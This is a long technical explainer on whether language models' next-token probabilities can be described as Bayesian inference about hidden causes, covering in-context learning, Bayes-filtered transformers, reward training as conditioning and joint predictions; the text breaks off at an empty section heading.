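# Latent beliefs in language models: explaining a distribution over texts by inference about hidden variables

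## A language model as a probability distribution over texts

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a text, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes an answer by drawing one piece according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the computation on the longer text. Nearly all language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. Developers adjust a transformer's numerical settings until it gives high probability to the pieces that actually come next in a very large body of writing.

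Text has causes that it does not state, such as its author, language and purpose. A reader who has worked out who wrote a text and why can often guess how it continues. One proposal explains language models' probabilities in a similar way. It holds that a model behaves as if it assigned a probability to each possible hidden cause, revised those probabilities with every new word, and averaged the predictions that follow from each cause, weighted by its probability. We call this the latent posterior account. Researchers who work with some version of it often speak of a model's "beliefs", but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

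### Tokens and the chain rule

A model predicts tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability of coming next and "banana" a very low one. The full output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, which add up to 1. Most models go through further training after the first round, much of it on human ratings of their answers. This changes the probabilities, but the output is still a list of the same kind.

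Probabilities for single tokens are enough to give a probability to a whole text. The rule for combining them is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and the bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.001 as the first token, "fell" 0.05 after "Snow", and a special end-of-text token 0.02 after "Snow fell". The complete text "Snow fell" then has probability 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a million. The probabilities of all possible texts, calculated this way, form a probability distribution over texts called the model's sequence law.

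Next-token probabilities for every possible beginning determine exactly one joint distribution over sequences, by a standard theorem cited in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026). Two models that give the same next-token probabilities after every beginning therefore have the same distribution over sequences, however differently they are built. The probabilities of all finite texts need not add up to 1, however. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) constructs a model with two letters in which the letter b can only be followed by another b. Its finite texts have a total probability of one third, and the remaining two thirds belongs to texts that never end. The paper also proves that this cannot happen with transformers.

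Several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "cats" may be one token, or "cat" followed by "s". Strictly, the probability of a string of characters is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it, as *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) points out. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the error from counting only the usual sequence. Including the others changed the logarithm of the probability by no more than 0.5% in most cases, but by more in texts with long, complex words. For most purposes, treating a text and its usual token sequence as the same thing causes little error.

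A sequence law is too large to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten tokens long. But one can compute the probability of any particular text, or sample texts from the model and study the sample. The latent posterior account is an attempt to describe the sequence law more briefly.

### Hidden causes and a pair of coins

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity assumed to have shaped the text. *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, a forum post, illustrates this with several texts that open with the same words and then diverge because they come from different sources, such as a Reddit user or an instruction manual. The latent variable here is the source, which stays the same throughout each text. The shared opening does not reveal the source, but each later word is evidence about it.

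Two coins are enough to show the arithmetic. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.9 and coin B with probability 0.1. Someone secretly picks one of the two at random, tosses it repeatedly, and writes H for heads and T for tails. The resulting text has a vocabulary of two tokens, and the latent variable is the choice of coin.

The prior is the probability of each coin before any toss, here 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the observed tosses given a particular coin. For a single head, it is 0.9 under coin A and 0.1 under coin B. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. After one head, the products are 0.45 and 0.05, so the posterior is 0.9 for coin A and 0.1 for coin B.

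The posterior predictive probability of heads is the average of the two coins' probabilities of heads, weighted by each coin's posterior probability. After one head, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This number reflects uncertainty about which coin is being tossed, since one coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the second toss is also a head, the posterior for coin A rises to 0.81/0.82, about 0.988, and the probability of a third head rises to about 0.89. If the second toss is a tail, the posterior returns to its value before any tosses.

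| Tosses so far | Posterior for coin A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| H H | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| H H H | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| H T | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the chain rule, multiplying these predictions gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Averaging over the coins without any updating gives the same result, 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41. A mixture of sources and a predictor that updates a posterior token by token describe the same probability distribution over sequences.

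For any list of candidate causes h, the general formula, which Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, use for a discrete set of hypotheses, is

P(next token | text so far) = Σₕ P(next token | h) × P(h | text so far)

The same method works for real writing, except that each candidate's prediction must also depend on the preceding words, because they affect the next word as well as the hidden cause does. The candidates can also be much more complex than coins. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained only on artificial languages, with a new language for every training sequence. The ideal predictor for such data weights each possible language by how well it accounts for the tokens so far, then averages the languages' predictions using those weights.

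### Getting 0.82 without a coin

The formula specifies which number a machine should produce, but not how to produce it. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of coin A by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so a program can compute this number exactly by keeping a running count of heads minus tails and putting that count into a fixed formula. A cruder program could instead store a table with an entry for each of the 2,047 possible sequences of up to ten tosses, and return 0.82 when it looks up the sequence H. Neither program contains a variable called "coin", but a mathematician would still be right to describe the predictions of both as a posterior predictive over two coins.

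In *Bayes-filtered transformers*, Wei considers transformers trained on sequences generated by first drawing a task from a prior and then drawing data from that task. In the ideal case, such a transformer's next-token prediction equals the posterior predictive, although Wei notes that the network never explicitly represents a posterior. Trained networks only approximate this ideal.

Commercial language models are a harder case, since nobody drew their training texts from a known list of causes with known probabilities. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) addresses the general question of whether a latent variable can still be associated with a predictor whose training involved no explicit one. Theorems show that it can if the predictor's forecasts are consistent with one another in certain ways, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models' forecasts are. There is also an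 argument that training on text pushes a model towards this kind of prediction anyway.

### Activations, the residual stream and probes

Two programs can produce the same outputs through different internal computations, and researchers can inspect a neural network's computations. A transformer computes its prediction in a series of layers. The intermediate numbers it produces for a particular text are its activations. They depend on the text, unlike the weights, which training sets and which stay the same across texts.

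For each token of the text, the network keeps a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It is a list of numbers, hundreds in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, that starts as a code for the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The prediction of the next token depends only on the final state of the stream at the last token, so information from earlier in the text can affect the prediction only if it has reached that state.

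A linear probe is a formula, separate from the network, that estimates a quantity from the network's activations by multiplying each activation by a fixed weight and adding the results. To look for the posterior over the two coins, a researcher would run a network on thousands of toss sequences, compute the correct posterior for each by Bayes' rule, fit the probe on some of the sequences, and check its accuracy on the others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists the residual stream as the most common place to apply a probe.

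Researchers keep the formula simple because a powerful probe might carry out the inference itself, from raw information about the tosses, and they would then wrongly credit the network with it. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) notes that a linear probe makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Even if the probe does not do the inference itself, its success shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers can train successful probes on activations that have no causal connection to the output. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the predictions change too.

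### Three claims under the word "belief"

We can use these tools to distinguish the things people mean when they say that a model "believes" the coin is coin A.

People who say that a language model infers hidden variables may mean only that its predictions fit a posterior. This claim is about the model's distribution over texts, so one can test it without examining the network's internals, by comparing the model's probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives. The stored table of coin predictions passes this test. "Latent belief" is a convenient term for the posterior that the latent posterior account attributes to a model in a given context, provided the term is not taken to imply anything about the model's internals.

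They may mean that the network encodes the posterior, in the sense that one can recover it from the activations. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They define beliefs as posteriors over latent variables and look for them inside Llama-3.2, a family of open models from Meta, as it processes a list of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The latent variables are the centre and width of the curve, and linear probes could recover the centre from the activations. In the coin example, this claim is hard to distinguish from the claim about predictions, because anyone who knows both coins can calculate the posterior from the output: (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. The difference matters when the hidden variable has too many possible values for the next-token probabilities to determine the posterior.

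Or they may mean belief in the sense that people have beliefs. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a belief as an attitude towards a proposition, such as the proposition that it is hot outside, and credence as a numerical degree of belief. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) ranks their theories by how much they require of the believer's internal structure. According to the least demanding theories, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Most theories require more than information. As *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, an internal state can carry information about the world without being a belief.

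A forum post, *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe*, uses the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" as an example. The tower carries that information but believes nothing. Everyone in the discussion thought that a program has the belief if it books a hotel in Paris when its user asks for a trip to the tower. They disagreed about whether a bare language model that only completes the sentence correctly has it too.

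A posterior over hidden causes may also be about something different from a human belief. If a model is given the first page of a flat-earth pamphlet, a good prediction of the rest will be based on the inference that the author thinks the Earth is flat. This posterior is about the author and should not be read as the model's own opinion about the Earth.

These distinctions matter in practice because people increasingly want to know what a model takes to be true, or what it has settled on before writing it down. Chalmers observes that safety researchers have to distinguish a system that believes a war has broken out from one that has war as its goal, and a list of the concepts active in the network would not show which is which. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and explains its recommendations. An employer would want to check whether each explanation matches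 what drove the recommendation. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that deception is defined in terms of beliefs, so measuring it requires a way to find out what those beliefs are.

Any tool for these purposes has to rest on one of the three claims, and each claim supports different uses. If a model's predictions fit a posterior, an observer can use that posterior to forecast what the model will write in similar contexts. If the network also encodes the posterior and uses it, a monitor could in principle read it before the model writes anything. Accusing a model of lying requires the claim that it has beliefs in the human sense, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false.

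## The argument that predicting text amounts to inferring hidden variables

During training, nobody tells a language model who wrote a text or why. The data contain only tokens. There is an argument that the model will nevertheless come to predict as if it were inferring such things. It has three premises:

1. Texts come from a mixture of hidden sources. Each source turns up with some prior probability and makes some texts more likely than others.
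2. Of all possible predictors, the posterior predictive of that mixture has the lowest average training loss.
3. Trained models come close to the lowest possible loss.

If these claims hold, a trained model's predictions are close to a posterior predictive distribution that averages over the hidden sources. The claim about the lowest loss is a theorem with a short proof. It is less certain that text comes from a mixture of sources, that trained models get close to the minimum loss, and what happens when developers train a model further on something other than text prediction.

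### Why log loss favours the posterior predictive

During training, the log loss on each token of a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is 0 for a token given probability 1 and, using natural logarithms, 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5. By the chain rule, the losses for all the tokens in a text x add up to −log π(x), where π(x) is the model's probability for the whole text.

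Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, work out which predictor has the lowest average loss. Suppose that source h turns up with probability P(h) and then produces text x with probability P(x | h). The average loss is

Σₕ P(h) Σₓ P(x | h) × (−log π(x)) = −Σₓ P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σₕ P(h) P(x | h)

The right-hand side no longer contains the source, so the source affects the loss only through how common each text is overall. The loss is the sum of the entropy of P, which does not depend on the model, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ π) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/π(x)), which measures how far π is from P. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when π(x) = P(x) for every text. A model with this distribution over whole texts must also make the next-token predictions that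 follow from it, which for a mixture of sources are the posterior predictive.

The two coins from the previous section show this at a single position. Of all the sequences that begin with a head, 82% continue with another head. Predicting 0.82 for the second head gives an average loss of 0.471. Predicting 0.9, which would be correct if the coin were certainly A, gives 0.501, and predicting 0.5, which ignores the first toss, gives 0.693. The training data contain no mention of coins, but the prediction with the lowest average loss takes both coins into account.

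Not knowing the true source h adds at most −log P(h) to the posterior predictive's total log loss, however long the text. For the two coins, this bound is 0.69, the log loss from predicting one fair coin flip.

### In-context learning as inference about a concept

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. For example, given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". This ability was puzzling because nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian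 interpretation of in-context learning and lists several later papers that relax their assumptions.

On their explanation, GPT-3 was trained on many short biographies, in which a nationality usually follows a name. The examples in the prompt are evidence for this latent "concept", and the model continues the text accordingly. But a real biography goes on from nationality to occupation, not to another person's name, so the whole prompt is improbable under the distribution the model learned. Inference suited to ordinary documents might therefore not find the right concept.

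Xie and colleagues assume that every training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among unobserved states and emits a token from each. The concept θ sets the probabilities of moving between states. A prompt consists of n examples of k tokens each, separated by a delimiter such as a line break and all produced under the same concept θ*. The posterior weight of another concept θ relative to θ* is proportional to exp(n × r), where r is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, averaged over the examples. If r converges to a negative value, the relative weight of θ shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

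Whether r is negative depends on how the evidence inside the examples compares with the misleading evidence at the joins between them. The concept θ* is distinguishable if, for every rival θ,

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the k tokens of an example, how strongly each token favours θ* over θ on average. The right side is an upper bound on the error from the delimiter and the unnatural start of each example. Longer examples help because they add terms to the left side. When the condition holds, the model's most probable answer converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples grows. The theorem does not cover the model's probabilities for the other answers. It assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that θ* is one of the concepts in that distribution.

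Xie and colleagues then built GINC, a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. They trained transformers on it, and also LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Both types learned from examples in the prompt, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the training documents all came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt did not help. Models trained on random transitions also failed to learn from the prompt, so exposure to varied sequences was not enough. The models also failed on prompts from concepts absent from the training data. An ideal Bayesian predictor would fail on those prompts too, because it would assign the concepts zero prior probability.

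### Bayes-filtered transformers

The GINC experiments measured how often the networks' top answers were right. A stricter test compares a network's probabilities with the exact posterior predictive, which requires knowing the prior and the likelihoods. This is possible with Bayes-filtered transformers, the networks from the previous section whose training sequences come from tasks drawn from a known prior. Ortega and colleagues observed that, to a predictor that has seen the tokens so far but not the task, each new training token is a draw from the posterior predictive. The networks are called Bayes-filtered because Bayes' rule has, in this sense, already filtered their training data.

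Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, treat each task as a predictor k, which gives a distribution over the next token for every possible history. After the tokens y₁ … yₙ, the ideal Bayes-filtered transformer predicts

π(y | y₁ … yₙ) = ∫ k(y | y₁ … yₙ) Π(dk | y₁ … yₙ)

where Π(dk | y₁ … yₙ) ∝ k(y₁) × k(y₂ | y₁) × … × k(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) × Π₀(dk)

Here Π₀ is the prior over tasks and Π(· | y₁ … yₙ) is the posterior. An integral replaces the earlier sum because there may be a continuous range of tasks. If the tasks are coins whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the formula gives (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2) as the probability that the next toss is heads.

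The equation is exact only with unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the answer, and perfect optimisation. Bayes-filtered transformers are also used in practice, and Aswadi and colleagues point out that they include TabPFN, a leading tool for making predictions from small tables of data. For general language models, however, the mixture is an assumption.

### Whether text is really a mixture

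In one sense the assumption cannot be wrong, because one can write any distribution over texts as a mixture in which every possible text has its own source, which produces only that text. After a few words, the posterior covers all the complete texts that begin with those words, and averaging over it gives back the original predictions. Ortega and colleagues describe a more interesting version, in which the sources are computer programs that each print one fixed sequence, and shorter programs have a higher prior probability.

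So the claim that a model's predictions are a posterior predictive has no content by itself. It becomes informative when someone specifies the latent variable and the prediction that goes with each of its values, especially when a small number of sources accounts for many texts. The GINC results are informative in this way. Five concepts were enough to describe the data, and the ability to learn from examples disappeared when Xie and colleagues removed the mixture.

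Useful mixtures are not unique either. For a library of texts by two authors on two subjects, the latent variable can be the author, the subject, or the pair. If one works out the predictions for each value from the texts in the library, all three descriptions assign the same probability to any given text. Describing a model as inferring the author therefore does not contradict describing it as inferring the subject.

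Some latent variables are real causes of the text, such as its author, but Ortega and colleagues show that latent variables can also arise from the limits of the predictor. Suppose a single process generates one endless sequence, and the predictor has a finite memory. The predictor must repeatedly return to some memory state. Each return begins what is, for the predictor, a new sequence, and the condition of the process at that moment acts as the hidden source. The hidden variables here therefore depend on what the predictor can remember as well as on where the text came from.

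### Average loss and unusual prompts

The claim that trained models come close to the minimum also needs qualification, because developers can only minimise the loss on the texts they have. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) notes that the lowest loss on a finite set of sequences belongs to a model that reproduces the frequencies in that set, if the network can represent them. For long documents, such a model has memorised its training data. The argument therefore has to be about the loss on new texts from the same sources. That loss depends on how the network generalises, which the derivation does not cover.

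Generalisation can even move a network systematically away from the optimum. Aswadi and colleagues describe earlier experiments with transformers trained on a finite list of tasks. When the list was short, the predictions resembled those from a posterior over the listed tasks. When it was long, they resembled those from a posterior over the whole continuous family from which the researchers had drawn the list, although keeping to the list would have given a lower loss. The predictions still fitted a posterior predictive, but its prior was broader than the distribution of training tasks.

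A more serious limitation is that training loss is an average, so common contexts dominate it. Suppose a model's average loss per text exceeds the minimum by δ. In a context that occurs with probability p, the KL divergence between the correct prediction and the model's prediction could be as large as δ/p. With δ = 0.01 and a context that opens one text in a million, this bound is 10,000, which rules out practically nothing. Ortega and colleagues therefore assume a close fit only for the most probable sequences, and they call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimum.

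Prompts are often unusual contexts, and in the GINC experiments two networks with similar loss on ordinary documents differed in their accuracy on prompts. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the largest transformer had a loss of 1.33 on new documents and answered about 85% of the longest prompts correctly. An LSTM had a slightly worse loss, 1.35, but answered about 96% correctly. Rearranging the same four examples also changed one transformer's accuracy by between 10 and 40%. This variation does not refute the account, because each example in a hidden Markov model affects what is likely to come next, so exact inference would also depend somewhat on the order. The difference between the two networks is harder to reconcile with the account, because at least one of them must have been well short of the best possible answers on prompts.

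Models may still infer latent variables from unusual prompts, and GPT-3's handling of lists of examples suggests that they often do. But a low average loss does not guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from experiments on such prompts.

### What the fit implies about the network

Ortega and colleagues write that their systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. The derivation is about outputs, so the stored table of coin predictions in the previous section would satisfy it. But it does imply that a network that carries a memory forward must be in different states after two histories that call for different predictions, now or later. Its memory must hold a sufficient statistic, a summary as useful for prediction as the full history.

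For coins of unknown bias, the numbers of heads and tails are a sufficient statistic. Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten tosses of such coins and plotted its memory states. The plot closely resembled the grid of possible counts, on which HT and TH share a point. But training does not require the smallest possible summary, and networks that start from different random weights can learn different summaries. A transformer has even less need to summarise, since it can use its activations at every earlier token.

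Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to derive the form of the internal representation as well. In their model, a text reflects a set of discrete concepts c, such as its topic or sentiment, and the context x affects the next token y only through these concepts. They consider the vector f(x) from which the network's last layer computes the next-token probabilities, and show that under certain conditions

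f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

The brackets hold a list of log posterior probabilities, one for each combination of concepts. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. If this is right, the network's activations encode the posterior linearly.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The network has learned the true next-token probabilities.
- There are enough tokens whose output weights differ in linearly independent ways. This is easy to satisfy.
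- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- Changing from one of these tokens to another makes little difference to the posterior over concepts, both with the context and without it.

Some of the conditions that Liu and colleagues call mild are demanding. One is that the context can affect the next token only through the concepts, so the "concepts" must include every detail that matters for the next token, such as a half-finished name. The approximation is also best when little doubt remains about the concepts, so it is least reliable for ambiguous contexts, where a posterior would be most interesting.

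The evidence from real models is indirect, since nobody can list all the concepts behind a real text. Liu and colleagues used 27 sets of word pairs that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, they measured the direction in which each concept changes the activations and trained a linear classifier to detect it. Each classifier aligned with the direction of its own concept much more than with the others, as their theorem predicts. But other theories also predict linear directions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) derive them partly from a tendency of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to align the vectors that represent the same concept. The word-pair results are therefore stronger evidence that concepts have linear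 representations than that activations contain log posteriors.

### Training on rewards

The argument so far applies to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train a chatbot further, and one common method gives a numerical reward r(x) to each text x that the model writes. This method does not train the model to minimize log loss on existing text, so the derivation no longer applies directly.

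Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that a Bayesian description survives. If training maximised reward alone, the best model would produce only the single text with the highest reward. To prevent this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model π₀, so that training maximises the average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π₀). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

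π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, takes one line. Substituting π* into the training objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. The clearest case is a ban on swearing. The optimal model gives probability zero to texts with a swear word and keeps the relative probabilities of all the others, which is what conditioning on "this text contains no swear word" means.

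The hypotheses in this version of Bayes' rule are whole texts, not authors or tasks. The effect on the hidden sources is visible in an example with two tosses of the secretly chosen coin, where the reward triples the weight of every text that ends in heads.

| Text | Probability before | Weight from reward | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H H | 0.41 | 3 | 0.615 |
| H T | 0.09 | 1 | 0.045 |
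| T H | 0.09 | 3 | 0.135 |
| T T | 0.41 | 1 | 0.205 |

The reward depends only on the second toss, yet the probability that the first toss is heads rises from 0.5 to 0.66. This happens because coin A usually begins with heads and earns more reward, which raises its prior probability from 0.5 to 0.7. Coin A's probability of heads on the second toss also rises, from 0.9 to 0.96. The new distribution is still a mixture of two sources, but the prior has changed and the sources have shifted towards rewarded texts. The same calculation works for any mixture and any reward, so on the latent posterior account, post-training should favour the sources whose texts earn high rewards.

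How well this describes actual chatbots is uncertain. The formula gives the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in practice, average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the pretrained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and doubts that the mathematical result carries over to early stopping. The formula is probably best treated as a guide to the direction of the change.

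### Predicting a text and choosing an answer

Even if a chatbot's distribution over sequences is still a posterior predictive, its probabilities may no longer mean what they did before the model was trained as a chatbot. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, distinguish estimating a distribution from predicting a response. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model that completes the sentence "The coin landed on" should match how often writers put "heads" there, which may differ from 70% because people do not report every toss faithfully. If the model instead has to guess the next toss, it should always output "heads", because that guess is right most often. Its probability for "heads" should then be close to 1, even though it may have enough information to put the chance at 70%.

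Pretraining teaches a model to estimate a distribution, while fine-tuning on good answers and training on rewards push it towards choosing responses. The two stages don't separate these tasks completely, because a pretrained model given a question can predict the answer of someone who is trying to be right. Wagner and Abend compare the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes these words in a question about which word is most likely to come next. After the first prompt, the probability of "are" should match its frequency in similar texts. After the second, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. They conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to treat a difference between the two probabilities as a defect of the model.

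Their own analysis of such answers has the form of a latent posterior. The latent variable is a way of responding, f, such as reporting what one saw or making the best guess:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(f | prompt), summed over every f that gives this answer

and P(f | prompt) ∝ P(f) × P(prompt | f)

Training on rewards changes the prior P(f), and examples in the prompt change the posterior by making some ways of responding more likely than others. This is close to the idea that a chatbot's persona is a latent variable. A near-certain answer may therefore reflect certainty about how to respond, even if the model is still very uncertain about the coin. For this reason, Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model to state its probability for an event in words or numbers instead of reading it from the token probabilities. They add that stated probabilities have problems too, since the order in which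 a question lists the options can affect a model's answer.

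## What a single next-token distribution leaves undetermined

Suppose a model does estimate the chance that a coin lands heads, and its probability for "heads" is 0.5. Two situations would justify this number. The coin may be fair, in which case there is nothing more to learn about it. Or it may be the secretly chosen coin from the earlier sections, either coin A (90% heads) or coin B (10% heads), and the text so far doesn't show which. An observer who sees only the prediction, and doesn't know which coins are possible, can't tell whether there is anything to infer.

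### Ignorance and chance

The two situations give different probabilities when the model predicts several tosses together. A probability for several future tokens or answers together is called a joint prediction.

| Outcome | Fair coin | Coin A or coin B, equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads on the next two tosses | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads on the next ten tosses | 0.001 | 0.17 |

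A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Coin A does so about a third of the time, and the coin being tossed has an even chance of being A. Each coin's tosses are independent, but when we don't know which coin is being tossed, a first head makes a second more likely because it is evidence for coin A.

Statisticians call uncertainty about the fixed fact epistemic, and the chance that remains in each draw aleatoric. Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, separate the two with the law of total variance. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, and a toss counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then

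Var(toss) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. For the fair coin they are 0.25 and 0, and for the secretly chosen coin they are 0.09 and 0.16. Both pairs add up to 0.25, and the next-token distribution determines only the total.

The distribution over sequences still contains the missing information, because after one head, the probability of a second is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.82 for the other. An observer can therefore obtain joint predictions from any language model by adding hypothetical tokens to the context, running the model again and applying the chain rule.

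Two tosses may still be too few. In a third situation, the coin has two heads with probability 0.32, has two tails with probability 0.32, and is fair with probability 0.36. Every sequence of one, two or three tosses has the same probability in this situation as when the coin is A or B. For instance, three heads have probability 0.365 in both. The probabilities first differ at four tosses. Four heads have probability 0.328 if the coin is A or B and 0.343 in the third situation. In general, the probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ over the prior, so each additional toss gives one more such average.

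Ray, Riechers and Shai describe a more complicated source, with six hidden states and three tokens. A posterior over the six states has five independent numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1, while a next-token distribution over three tokens has only two. Many different posteriors must therefore lead to the same prediction.

When a transformer learns to predict a number, researchers often compare even less than the next-token distribution, checking only whether the model's average prediction matches that of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Aswadi and colleagues give an example of what this can miss. The task is to infer the coefficients w₁ and w₂ in y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, plus some noise, from one observation in which x₁, x₂ and y all equal 1. One prior is a bell curve, which favours sharing the effect equally between the coefficients. The other is a spike-and-slab prior, which favours coefficients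 at or near zero, so probably only one coefficient is responsible for the effect. Both posteriors have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, both therefore give an average prediction of 0, but the predicted distribution of y has one peak under the first prior and two under the second.

Comparing the full forecasts would reveal this difference. But Aswadi and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when the outcomes are tokens from a fixed list and the latent variable is the set of their probabilities. The next-token distribution is then the posterior mean, so two posteriors whose means agree at every position of a text give identical predictions throughout it, and telling them apart requires other continuations.

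### What joint predictions are good for

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact relation between errors in joint predictions and errors in the posterior. An unknown "environment" determines how likely each outcome is for each input, and a predictor has learned about it from data. The paper measures the KL divergence between the ideal joint prediction for the next τ outcomes and the predictor's own. If the inputs cover every case and some technical conditions hold, this divergence converges, as τ grows, to the KL divergence between the true posterior over environments and the predictor's. Any error in the predictor's posterior therefore produces an error in its joint predictions when τ is large enough.

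Errors that don't show up in single predictions can also lead to bad decisions. In one example, a service recommends two films to a customer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. One film is almost certain to please the first type and displease the second, and another is almost certain to do the reverse. Two other films each please one type with probability 0.73 and the other with probability 0.5. Judged one at a time, these two are better, because each has about a 0.62 chance of pleasing the customer, compared with 0.5 for each of the first two. But a customer who gets both of them has a more than 10% chance of liking neither, while the first two together are almost certain to include a film the customer likes.

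Joint predictions also show which experiments are worth running. Wen and colleagues imagine a row of K slot machines. All but the last pay out half the time, and the last either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The predicted chance of a payout on a single play is therefore 0.5 for every machine. The sensible strategy is to try the last machine once, but a player who has only these single predictions cannot distinguish it from the others, and needs a number of attempts proportional to K to find the best machine.

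A system trained only on next-token prediction can still need the information used for joint predictions. Wen and colleagues prove this for a predictor that updates a memory after each observation. If its one-step predictions from some point on have a total expected error of at most ε, its memory at that point must hold all but at most ε nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) of the information in the past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes. The requirement comes from making a long run of good predictions, since a single good prediction does not need this information. The result extends the earlier point about sufficient statistics to predictors that make small errors, but it does not guarantee that a real network predicts well.

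Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022) found in *The Neural Testbed* that some popular methods of estimating uncertainty produce trained networks that do well on single predictions but poorly on joint ones. Joint predictions are also harder to test. If the tester draws inputs at random, the number of outcomes that a test must combine to tell good estimates of uncertainty from bad ones grows greatly with the dimension of the inputs, according to *Evaluating high-order predictive distributions in deep learning* (2022).

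### Training a model on pairs of answers

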